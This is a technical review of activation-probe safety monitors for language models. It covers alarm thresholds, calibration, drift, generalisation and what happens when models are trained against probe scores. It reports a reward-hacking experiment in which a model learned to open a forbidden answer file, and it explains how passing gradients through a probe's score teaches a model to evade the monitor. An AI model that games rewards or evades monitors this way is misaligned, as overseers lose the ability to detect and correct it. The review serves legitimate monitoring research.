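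During training, the method averages the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, so a single high-scoring window has less influence. For harmless exchanges, it also penalises variation among the higher-scoring windows, which discourages isolated spikes. It omits this penalty for harmful exchanges because real evidence of harm can appear in several separate places, and penalising variation in those exchanges made detection worse.

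The overlap between windows weakens the requirement for eight of them. Each token belongs to 16 consecutive windows, so one extreme enough token score can produce all eight of the highest windows. Choosing windows that don't overlap would test more strictly whether the evidence comes from different parts of the text.

The method nevertheless improved detection on weapons-related exchanges about biology and chemistry. He and colleagues report a 35.55% gain in recall over strong streaming probes at a false positive rate of 1%. On general high-stakes conversations, they measured a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates. The new method beat Cunningham and colleagues' method by only 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points and trailed the best alternative by up to 1.4. These conversations averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the biology and chemistry exchanges, so a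 rule that looks for repeated evidence has much less text to search.

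## Setting the alarm threshold

Once a monitor gives each exchange a single score, the operator has to choose the score above which it raises an alarm. A monitor with a high AUROC can still lack a usable threshold, because harmless exchanges may outnumber harmful ones by thousands to one in live traffic.

### When harm is rare

Suppose a monitor screens a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. At a threshold with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, it flags 90 harmful exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 0.9%. A higher threshold with 70% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate gives 70 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, for a precision of 6.5%.

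Both thresholds could belong to the same excellent monitor. If the two classes' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with averages 3.6 standard deviations apart, both options are available and the monitor's AUROC is 0.995.

Precision also depends on how common the harm is. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. With 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the team gets 450 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so nearly half the alarms are real. If the false positive rate is actually 1.5%, the false alarms rise to about 750.

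Real probes can do much worse at low false positive rates than their AUROC suggests. For *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, from indirect to blunt. For 344 of them, Gemma-4-31B refused the blunt version but answered a softer one. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91 on the indirect versions of all 647 requests. The table shows how many of the 344 got past three activation monitors at different false positive rates. Latent Guard is Karne's reimplementation of the harmfulness detector described earlier.

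| False positive rate | Missed by linear probe | Missed by attention probe | Missed by Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 338 | 337 | 320 |
| 1% | 270 | 259 | 261 |
| 5% | 160 | 130 | 199 |
| 10% | 107 | 93 | 170 |

With the threshold set for a 0.1% false alarm rate, the linear probe caught 6 of the 344 requests. At a 10% rate it caught 237, but it would also raise about 100,000 false alarms in a million exchanges.

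Recall at a low false positive rate can rise while AUROC falls. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) trained a refusal predictor to perform well at false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for a 10% false positive rate, recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell. The evidence for the training method is weaker, because Gao had already seen the test results and a version aimed at a 5% rate reduced recall from 71.9% to 57.4%.

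### Reading the threshold off harmless traffic

The developer first collects exchanges like those the monitor will score in use, removes any harmful ones and scores the rest. The developer then decides what share of harmless exchanges may raise an alarm. If reviewers can handle 1,000 false alarms per million exchanges, that share is 0.1%. With 10,000 harmless exchanges, the threshold then goes between the tenth-highest and eleventh-highest scores. Finally, the developer measures recall on harmful examples that were not used to train the monitor or choose the threshold.

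Harmful exchanges left in the sample raise the threshold. If five of the ten highest-scoring exchanges were harmful, the actual false positive rate would be about 0.05%, and the monitor would miss more harm than necessary. Karne used 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, after dropping duplicates, long messages and conversations flagged as toxic. But cleaning can remove difficult harmless cases. Bista and colleagues warn that confirmed harmless examples are not a random sample, because they come from cases that an earlier filter cleared or a reviewer checked. Exchanges that a filter cleared are probably easier than average, so a threshold based on them would be too low.

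The sample used to set the threshold also has to resemble live traffic. Karne set thresholds to flag 1% of WildChat, but they flagged 2.0–3.6% of another chat collection. Cunningham and colleagues aimed for a rate of 0.1% on WildChat and measured refusal rates of 0.036–0.073% in production.

When examples are scarce, the developer can rotate them between choosing the threshold and testing it, as Bajwa and Poesio did when choosing a layer. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) divides its examples into ten parts for this rotation and averages the ten results.

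Measured recall also depends on the choice of harmful examples. At a 1% false positive rate, Karne's linear probe caught 67% of the indirect requests that the model refused but only 21% of those it answered. Recall over both groups would overstate how much harm the monitor prevents, because the model refuses many of the requests anyway.

### How many harmless examples

If the true false positive rate is 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 harmless exchanges gives about 10 alarms. The standard deviation is about √10, or 3, so the estimated rate is uncertain by roughly a third. A sample of 1,000 gives one alarm on average, and none 37% of the time. To reduce the uncertainty to about a tenth, the developer needs 100,000 exchanges, which give about 100 alarms with a standard deviation of about 10.

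Zero false alarms in a small sample is weak evidence that a threshold will raise few in use. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail that compares texts and found a threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless replies. At 95% confidence, this result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.5% on the same kind of task. On new kinds of legitimate task, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of another's.

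Gao gives the minimum sample for being 95% confident that the false positive rate is no higher than a limit α. The strictest threshold the sample can supply is its highest harmless score. That threshold is still too low if all m examples happen to fall below the score that a share α of harmless traffic exceeds, which has probability (1 − α)^m. Keeping this probability below 5% requires

m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

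This gives 59 examples for a limit of 5% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The examples must be independent, so 59 messages from one conversation would not be enough. In one experiment with a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 independent harmless task templates, too few to certify a threshold even for a 10% limit, which requires 29.

Greater certainty of staying within the false-alarm limit lowers recall, because it requires a higher threshold. With 10,000 harmless examples and a limit of 0.1%, Gao's method sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score, so only four examples exceed it, compared with ten under the simple procedure.

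Bista and colleagues use conformal calibration, which controls the false positive rate on average. For a new exchange, it computes

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of harmless examples and k is how many of them score at least as high as the new exchange. The monitor raises an alarm if p is no greater than the target rate. With 9,999 examples and a target of 0.1%, at most nine of them may score as high as the new exchange. The guarantee holds only if new harmless traffic comes from the same source as the examples, and it does not cover recall.

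Conformal calibration also handles tied scores safely. Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to rate emails for phishing, and it used only 11 different scores. A threshold tuned for a 1% false positive rate flagged 4.0% of legitimate test emails, probably mostly because no threshold can separate emails with the same score. Conformal calibration reduced the rate to 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. A probe's raw output has far more possible values, so ties should rarely matter unless the developer rounds it.

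### Weighing misses against false alarms

A developer can choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates, instead of fixing the false positive rate. Kramár and colleagues did this with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives (harmless security questions). One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as 10 points of missed attacks, or 25 points of false alarms on hard negatives. They wanted almost no alarms on ordinary prompts, but considered occasional alarms on hard negatives acceptable.

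These weights penalise a percentage point of false alarms more heavily than a percentage point of missed attacks, but the two points represent very different numbers of exchanges. In the example with a million exchanges, one point of false alarms is about 10,000 exchanges, while 10 points of missed attacks is only 10, so one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. If 1% of traffic were attacks, one missed attack would count as much as about 10 false alarms.

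The weights can also be used to compare the two thresholds in that example. Leaving out hard negatives and the division by the total weight, the costs are:

| Threshold | Cost with misses weighted 5 | Cost with misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 1% false positives | 50×0.01 + 5×0.10 = 1.00 | 50×0.01 + 1×0.10 = 0.60 |
| 70% recall, 0.1% false positives | 50×0.001 + 5×0.30 = 1.55 | 50×0.001 + 1×0.30 = 0.35 |

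A weight of 5 favours the lower threshold despite its 10,000 false alarms, while a weight of 1 favours the higher one. Kramár and colleagues originally used 1 but changed it because the probes missed too many attacks. After the change, the probe they later selected missed 8.6% of short attacks, down from 16.7%, and its false alarm rate on ordinary prompts rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. Some of the difference may come from the training run, since they also used the weights to choose which of 100 runs to keep.

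The validation data contained no hard negatives, so the weight of 2 affected the ranking of the finished detectors but not their thresholds. This may be one reason a linear probe with a moving average flagged 75% of harmless security chats. A developer who wants to protect security professionals from false alarms should include such chats in the data used to set the threshold.

### Turning scores into probabilities

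Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that 80% of exchanges with a score of 0.8 are harmful. Platt scaling is a simple way to calibrate a probe's raw output z:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

The developer fits a and b to labelled examples held out from the probe's training. If the output is already calibrated, the fit should give a = 1 and b = 0. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases. It can correct more complicated calibration errors but overfits more easily.

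Probes can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that judge whether medical statements are correct, across 16 combinations of language model and writing style. On average, the raw probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.341. Platt scaling reduced the gap to 0.135 and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.234. Even after Platt scaling, only one combination met the conventional standard of 0.05.

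A calibrated probability, like the output of logistic regression, is accurate only for data with the same mix of cases as the data used to fit it. If half the calibration data was harmful but only one in 10,000 live exchanges is, the operator has to divide the predicted odds of harm by 9,999.

Platt scaling turns scores into probabilities, which is useful when the operator wants to set the threshold by weighing missed attacks against false alarms. If one missed attack is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the operator should raise an alarm whenever the probability of harm exceeds about 0.1%. The scaling doesn't improve detection, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged as long as the slope a is positive.

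### Watching for drift

A threshold can become wrong as users and topics change. Bista and colleagues note that if a share ε of harmless traffic changes, the false positive rate can exceed its target by at most ε. This still allows a large increase when the target is 0.1%. If 1% of traffic shifts to a new kind of harmless exchange and the monitor flags all of it, the rate rises to about 1.1%.

The operator can look for drift by counting alarms. A monitor that raises 1,000 false alarms a day should vary by only about 32 by chance, although real traffic also varies between weekdays and weekends. For smaller, lasting changes, *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes online change-point detection, which updates a statistic after each observation and warns when the statistic passes a limit. For example, the operator could subtract 1,050 from each day's alarm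 count and add the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. If the daily count rose to 1,100, the total would reach 150 in about three days.

The alarm count is a poor guide to recall when harm is rare. In the million-exchange example, if recall fell from 70% to zero, the count would fall only from about 1,070 to 1,000. The operator therefore needs to keep testing the monitor on known harmful examples, and to label a sample of alarms to find out whether attacks or unfamiliar harmless traffic caused an increase.

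Bista and colleagues recommend setting the threshold again, with fresh harmless data, after every change to the scoring system. For an activation monitor, this includes updates to the monitored model, because they can change the activations even if the probe stays the same.

### Several behaviours at once

Monitors for different behaviours need separate thresholds, and their false alarms add up. If ten monitors each have a false positive rate of 0.1%, together they can flag up to 1% of harmless exchanges, and they would flag almost that many if their errors were independent. An operator who wants a total rate of 0.1% has to divide it among the monitors, perhaps giving a larger share to the one for weapons advice than to the one for spam.

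In practice, overlap between false alarms may reduce the total only slightly. When Karne combined pairs of detectors that each flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the pairs flagged 1.5–1.9%, compared with 2% if there had been no overlap. These detectors were all for detecting harmful requests in general, so false alarms from detectors for unrelated behaviours would probably overlap even less.

Adding a second detector for the same behaviour also uses up the allowance. Karne tested 21 pairs of detectors, counting an alarm from either one, and raised both thresholds until each pair flagged 1% in total. No pair missed fewer of the 344 requests than the best single detector. Using the second detector only to check the first one's alarms avoids this problem.

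### Repeated checks in one conversation

Checking every turn of a conversation adds false alarms in the same way as taking a maximum over more tokens. If each check has a false positive rate p and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 5% per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm after 10 checks and 64% after 20. A rate of 0.1% gives 4.9% over a 50-turn conversation with one check per turn. Correlated errors tend to lower the real figure, but the rate per check alone isn't enough to calculate it.

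To control false alarms per conversation, the developer takes the highest score from each harmless conversation and sets the threshold so that only the target fraction of these scores exceeds it. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 0.1% per 50-turn conversation would require a rate of about 0.002% per check, with one check per turn.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, using detectors that score text. A single threshold generally kept false alarms within the target. It also caught problems earlier than a more complex method based on sequential hypothesis tests, which models the scores at each step separately. The more complex method sometimes caught more problems. A single threshold does not account for scores that change systematically as a conversation gets longer. Schirmer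 and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each step as a possible improvement.

If an agent retries failed tasks, the operator may need to count false alarms over all the attempts at each task. Gao tested this by running an agent ten times on each task. The agent encountered malicious instructions hidden in its tool results. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts. But with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of tasks over all ten attempts, the probe detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent followed the hidden instructions at least once.

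## Testing on unfamiliar inputs and new model versions

A monitor's measured recall and false positive rate apply only to inputs like those in the test, processed by the same version of the model. After launch, users send inputs with topics and formats missing from the developer's data, and the developer eventually replaces the model. Either change can make the monitor unreliable, so each needs its own test.

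### Why an ordinary test split is too easy

Developers often shuffle their examples, train a probe on 80% of them and test it on the other 20%. The test examples come from the same datasets as the training examples and share their formatting and phrasing. If all the harmful examples come from a jailbreak collection and all the harmless ones are company emails, a probe can get a perfect score by recognising emails. It would then miss an attack hidden in an email, and the developers would not learn this from the test.

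*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates the scores of probes for malicious prompts. Its benchmark combines 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can label prompts from these eleven correctly just by recognising the dataset. A linear classifier identified the source dataset from activations 89% of the time.

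A harder test is to train on all but one dataset, test on the one left out, and repeat this for every dataset. Fomin merged two similar datasets, which left 17 rounds. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with random splits but 0.912 with whole datasets left out, so the share of harmful–harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.920 for Gemma-3-27B, and from 0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829 for two small Qwen models.

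Six of the datasets come with an official test split, which allows a comparison of accuracy one dataset at a time:

| Dataset | Accuracy on its test split | Accuracy when left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples of each dataset, which could explain the small gaps for Safeguard and Deepset but not the four larger gaps.

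It is hard to predict which datasets a probe will do poorly on. The Llama probe caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections aimed at agents, while the probe for the smallest Qwen model caught none. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the Llama probe caught only 43%. Reading the activations at the last formatting token instead of at the end of the user's message raised this to 65%, perhaps because activations there also reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

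The figure of 0.912 may slightly understate how well the probes rank examples. Fomin pooled the scores of 17 separately trained probes, and some of the misranked pairs may come from differences between the probes' scales. But accuracy on individual datasets, which doesn't depend on pooling, also fell.

Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, raised average accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. One remedy removed the 16 directions that best identified the source dataset. This raised recall by 21 points on LLMail, a set of attacks on an email assistant, but lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent. Fomin concludes that the directions for dataset identity and for malicious content partly overlap, so removing one damages the other.

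### Hard negatives and a words-only baseline

Leaving out datasets doesn't help much if the remaining harmless examples are all easy. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested probes on 655 toxic prompts and two kinds of harmless prompt. When the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.944. When they were 1,319 prompts from OR-Bench that sound harmful but aren't, the probes on four base models scored between 0.669 and 0.840.

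The developer should also compare the probe with a classifier that is given only the words of the prompt. If the classifier does as well, the probe may only be detecting keywords. This comparison is most useful when the same words appear in both classes, as in XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that pairs questions such as how to kill a Python process with questions such as how to kill a person.

Tsatsos trained probes on seven groups of XSTest prompts and tested them on the eighth, keeping the safe and unsafe versions of each kind of question in the same group. The probes had an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best words-only classifier, which counted short sequences of letters, reached 0.728. On the OR-Bench prompts, the words-only classifier fell to 0.640 and the probes' advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The advantage was smallest for Llama-3.1-8B, where the margins of error overlapped.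 The probes detected something beyond the words, but how much depended on the test set.

The test should also include other languages and long texts. Translating both the harmful and the harmless examples keeps the content the same, so any drop in recall or rise in false alarms comes from the language. Long texts matter because some of the Gemini probes missed most long attacks. None of these tests covers deliberate evasion, which linear probes are known to be vulnerable to.

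### Probes that learned the phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) report the most pessimistic results in *False Sense of Security*. They trained classifiers on the last token's activation in the last layer of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on new examples from the same sources.

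Classifiers missed most malicious prompts from unfamiliar datasets. Those trained with BeaverTailsEval caught 10–43% of the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, and those trained with ForbiddenQuestions caught 0–15%. They also flagged 5–21% of harmless prompts from another instruction dataset. Larger models did no better. One likely reason for the missed prompts is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and the harmless Alpaca prompts are instructions, so a classifier could learn to treat instructions as harmless, including the many in AdvBench.

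Wang and colleagues tested whether phrasing alone could make the classifiers flag a prompt. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of malicious prompts with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers had flagged almost all of the original prompts, and they still flagged 63–92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o then reworded some of these harmless versions, the classifiers flagged 0–17% of the reworded prompts.

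The first result is strong evidence that phrasing can set off the alarm. It doesn't show that the classifiers ignored content, since replacing the harmful words reduced the alarms. The rewording result is harder to interpret because a classifier that labels any unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would also pass that test. The poor recall on HarmBench and AdvBench suggests that this may partly explain the result. Rewording the harmful prompts too would have shown whether the classifiers could still detect them.

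Individual words also affected the results. On XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words, the false positive rate was 40–80%. A simple word-count classifier correctly classified 84–100% of new examples from the training sources, so a probe can score well on those datasets without learning anything deeper.

When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, three of the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. These are mostly easy cases, but they include the two datasets on which the classifiers failed. The classifiers therefore probably failed because of how they learned from two narrow sources, not because the models lacked the information.

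### Synthetic training data that transferred

McKenzie and colleagues got much better results with entirely synthetic training data. They had GPT-4o generate high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then write messages for each one in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. Asking for examples directly had produced texts in which particular words revealed the category, so they also used a word-count classifier to find and remove examples dominated by words such as "minor" or "trivial".

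They tested the probes on six datasets from other sources, each with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples:

| Dataset | Contents | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations between people and an assistant | 2,984 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, in several languages | 1,513 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which the assistant uses tools | 734 |
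| MT Samples | Medical transcriptions | 604 |
| Mental Health | Messages about mental health | 540 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 |

The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, better than several text classifiers built from models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, including a Gemma-3-12B trained for the task. A trained Llama-3.1-8B did better than the probes, as did Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B when only prompted to classify the texts.

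The probes performed worse at strict thresholds. At a false positive rate of 1%, they also fell behind a prompted Llama-3.1-8B, which they had beaten on AUROC. This measurement is very rough for the smallest dataset, MTS Dialog, which has only 43 low-stakes test examples, so a single false alarm gives a false positive rate of 2.3%.

Single words could still mislead the probe. It flagged a message from someone who had collected a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Jokes sometimes lowered the scores of high-stakes messages, and so did ethical-sounding language, as in a prompt in favour of "responsible money laundering". A dangerous request also scored lower when it came after a request for a holiday itinerary.

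A few examples from live use can greatly improve a probe. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding 32 labelled examples from the target datasets raised the probes' average AUROC, and that with more examples the probes beat the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 target examples. The researchers didn't give the text classifiers the same extra training, so these results don't show that probes adapt better.

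GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probes may partly have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. People who checked the labels by hand largely agreed with them, sometimes more than with each other, but GPT-4o had already removed the ambiguous cases.

### Why the results differ

McKenzie and colleagues describe an average AUROC above 0.91 as robust generalisation, while Fomin presents a similar figure, 0.912, as evidence that benchmarks mislead. The match is a coincidence, since the tasks are different, but in both studies the probe ranks unfamiliar cases fairly well, though much less accurately than a random split would suggest.

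Wang and colleagues' results are worse, partly because they used a different measure, accuracy at a fixed threshold. This can drop sharply even when harmful examples still score higher than harmless ones. Suppose harmful examples score +4 and harmless ones −4 in training, with a threshold of 0. If harmful examples score −1 and harmless ones −5 on a new dataset, the AUROC is still 1, but recall falls from 100% to zero.

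This kind of shift happens in practice. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but they caught only 19–34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. The scores also ranked prompts less accurately on OR-Bench, so the shift explains only part of the drop.

The choice of test data can hide such a shift in scores. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, the high-stakes and low-stakes examples came from the same dataset, so the AUROC wouldn't change if an unfamiliar format lowered all the scores equally. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only malicious prompts, so the same shift would appear only as missed attacks. Live traffic mixes many formats, so an operator needs to know about both missed attacks and false alarms.

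Training data is probably the main reason the two studies' results differ. McKenzie and colleagues had one model write both classes and removed examples with obvious word cues. Wang and colleagues took each class from a different source, so a classifier could tell the classes apart by source as easily as by harm. Wang and colleagues' classifiers also used only the last token, which consistently performed worst in McKenzie and colleagues' comparison. The size of the monitored model probably explains little, since classifiers on 70- and 72-billion-parameter models failed as badly as the rest.

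Text classifiers have the same problem. Fomin tested two classifiers built to detect prompt injections. One detected only 8% of injections hidden in other material. The other detected nearly all the attacks in the benchmark, but also flagged 82% of harmless prompts.

The better detector also depends on the type of attack. Llama Guard caught 97% of plainly harmful requests but only 27% of hidden injections, with a false positive rate of 3.0%. The probe caught 65% of the harmful requests and 53% of the injections, with a similar false positive rate of 3.7%, even though it was not trained on the dataset being tested.

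### Moving a probe to a new model

A probe's weights correspond to particular directions in one model's activations. Further training can move those directions, and there is no reason to expect a completely different model to share them. However, many models are trained from the same base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, and a probe might keep working across them.

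Tsatsos trained a logistic regression probe on each of four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 series, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each probe was then used, unchanged, to score the activations of two successors to its base model. One successor was the developer's chat model. The other was a reasoning model made by distillation, which here meant training the base model on 800,000 examples produced with the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

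The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 31 to 35 degrees under distillation and by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. But the probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on the OR-Bench prompts. With only 450 XSTest prompts, small losses in AUROC are still possible, and the margins of error for the distilled models include losses of up to 0.045.

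Simple geometry explains why a rotation of 35 degrees does limited damage. Suppose the average scores of the two classes are D apart along the successor's own direction. If the old direction is at an angle θ to it, the gap along the old direction is

D cos θ

The cosine of 35° is 0.82, so 82% of the gap remains. If the scores vary as much along the old direction as along the new one, 82% of the gap measured in standard deviations remains too. The table shows what this would mean for bell-shaped scores whose averages are 2 standard deviations apart along the new direction, with the threshold reset to allow 1% false positives.

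| Rotation | Separation kept | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.92 | 37% |
| 17° | 96% | 0.91 | 34% |
| 35° | 82% | 0.88 | 25% |
| 60° | 50% | 0.76 | 9% |
| 90° | 0% | 0.50 | 1% |

Recall falls faster than AUROC. At 35 degrees, the AUROC drops by only 0.04, but the monitor loses a third of its true alarms.

On the distilled models, the actual probes kept 88–98% of the separation that a newly trained probe could find, more than the 82–86% predicted from the angles. The probe's weights don't point exactly along the difference between the averages, so part of the rotation may have been in directions that the probe ignores. This result comes from four models and has wide margins of error, and the chat models showed no consistent pattern.

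The rotation doesn't seem to be specific to safety. Tsatsos computed 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and most of them rotated by similar amounts. When the activations weren't standardised, the cosine of the angle of rotation in one model ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were included, because a few very large coordinates dominated it.

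A probe that still ranks prompts well on a new model version may need a new threshold. At the default threshold of a 50% estimated chance that a prompt is unsafe, the base models' probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes and threshold flagged 38–68%. These rates would be unacceptable if each alarm blocked a user, but the prompt set is deliberately difficult, and the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions.

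### Fine-tuning, quantisation and upkeep

Fine-tuning can change a model much less than distillation does. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested models trained from the same bases with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, and the probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Because these models had barely changed, the result doesn't show how the probe would perform after heavier reinforcement learning. Training aimed at the monitored behaviour, such as teaching a model to refuse more often, is more likely to affect the direction the probe uses.

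Quantisation stores each of the model's weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, which slightly changes every activation. A probe should tolerate random errors well. Suppose an activation with 4,096 entries has length 26, and rounding adds a random error of length 2.6. The error along any one direction would typically be 2.6/√4096, or about 0.04, which is small next to a projection of 5. Systematic errors could matter much more, especially in the very large coordinates. Tsatsos ran the 32-billion-parameter models in 4-bit form throughout, which shows that a probe can work on a quantised model, but not that a probe trained at 16 bits keeps working after quantisation.

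The developer should therefore keep the labelled texts, because activations saved from the old model can't be used to test the new one. After an update, they can run the texts through the new model and compare the old probe with a newly fitted one. On XSTest, refitting raised the AUROC by 0.006 to 0.033 over the old probe. That gain may be too small to justify collecting new labels, but refitting takes little effort if the labelled texts are already available. In either case, the developer needs fresh harmless traffic to set the threshold.

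### Training a model on its probe's score

Developers can also use a probe during training to discourage the behaviour it detects. This could make the probe less reliable, because a model can lower its probe score either by behaving better or by representing the same behaviour in a way the probe doesn't detect.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this at Goodfire. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to combine given numbers into a target number. The prompt gave a range containing the target, and the exact answer was in a file that the model had been told not to open. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded any correct solution, and within ten updates the model went from opening the file about 15% of the time to opening it every time.

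The researchers then subtracted a penalty from each attempt's reward:

r′ = r − λs

Here r is the usual reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and s is how many standard deviations the attempt's probe score lies above the average for a group of 32 attempts. Suppose λ is 0.4 and two attempts each earn a reward of 1. If the attempt that opened the file has s = 1.5 and the other has s = −0.5, their rewards become 0.4 and 1.2, so training favours the attempt that did not open the file.

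With this penalty, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96–98% of the puzzles without it. A penalty based on a random direction did not have this effect, and discarding the attempts that opened the file worked in only one of three runs. However, the target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could have learned this shortcut instead of solving the puzzles as intended.

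The improvement carried over to chess puzzles, which also came with a forbidden answer file. The model opened that file 99% of the time after ordinary training on the number puzzles, but at most 0.4% of the time after training with the penalty.

The effect on the monitor depended on how the score entered training. If training treats the score as a fixed number, it can lower the penalty only by making low-scoring text more likely. If training also passes gradients through the score, it can adjust the weights so that the same text produces a lower score, which directly trains the model to evade the probe. Fel and colleagues tried both approaches on the number puzzles and in a second experiment on harmful answers, then tested the original probe and a newly fitted one:

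| Task and measure | Original probe before training | Original probe, score fixed | Original probe, gradients through score | New probe, gradients through score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden file (average accuracy over the two classes) | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

Passing gradients through the score made the original probe nearly useless, but a new linear probe still detected the behaviour. With longer training on harmful answers, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30 in one model, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Treating the score as a fixed number damaged the probe much less, though the loss of 8 to 11 points on the puzzles would still matter at a strict threshold.

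Rotation alone doesn't explain the damage. In one run, the researchers computed the reward from a frozen copy of the original model, whose activations training couldn't change. The harmfulness direction in the trained model still rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. Under the simple assumptions used above, that rotation would have reduced it to about 0.77.

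In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about passing gradients through the score. When they kept the probe fixed, training moved the activations to the safe side of its boundary, but the model still gave harmful answers. When they updated the probe after every training step, harmful answers became much less common. The models rarely refused requests and instead reinterpreted them. One answered a question about making a bomb with a recipe for chicken fajitas. A newly trained probe worked about as well on the final model as on the original.

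In both studies, a new linear probe could still detect the behaviour. But Fel and colleagues found that the probe fitted before training deteriorated even with the regular updates, so an operator who kept using it would lose much of the protection. Fitting a new probe requires labelled examples, which are hard to get for deception and may not exist for new kinds of misconduct.

Both tests of the new probes also used existing examples. On the puzzles, for instance, Fel and colleagues ran the original model's attempts through the trained one. This tests whether the trained model still represents the old kind of cheating, but not whether a probe would catch a new kind that emerged because training penalised the old one. Extended training on harmful answers also produced long moralising passages and repeated refusals, which scored well but were not useful.

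Goodfire tested training on internal signals in models roughly 1/300th the size of the most advanced ones, according to Booth's TIME report, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Goodfire expects the method to work better in larger models because they should represent concepts more cleanly, but it hasn't tested this. A larger model might also learn more ways to satisfy the probe without changing its behaviour. Booth reports that some researchers consider such training taboo for this reason. A developer who uses it should treat the result as a new model version, and test and refit every monitor before relying on it.

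## Testing detectors of deception, reward hacking and persona change

A person can label a model's answer as deceptive only if they know what the model believed and why it gave that answer, and the text may not show either. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers still lack the labelled examples needed to show that a deception detector works. All three worked at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai also helped develop one of the best-known detectors.

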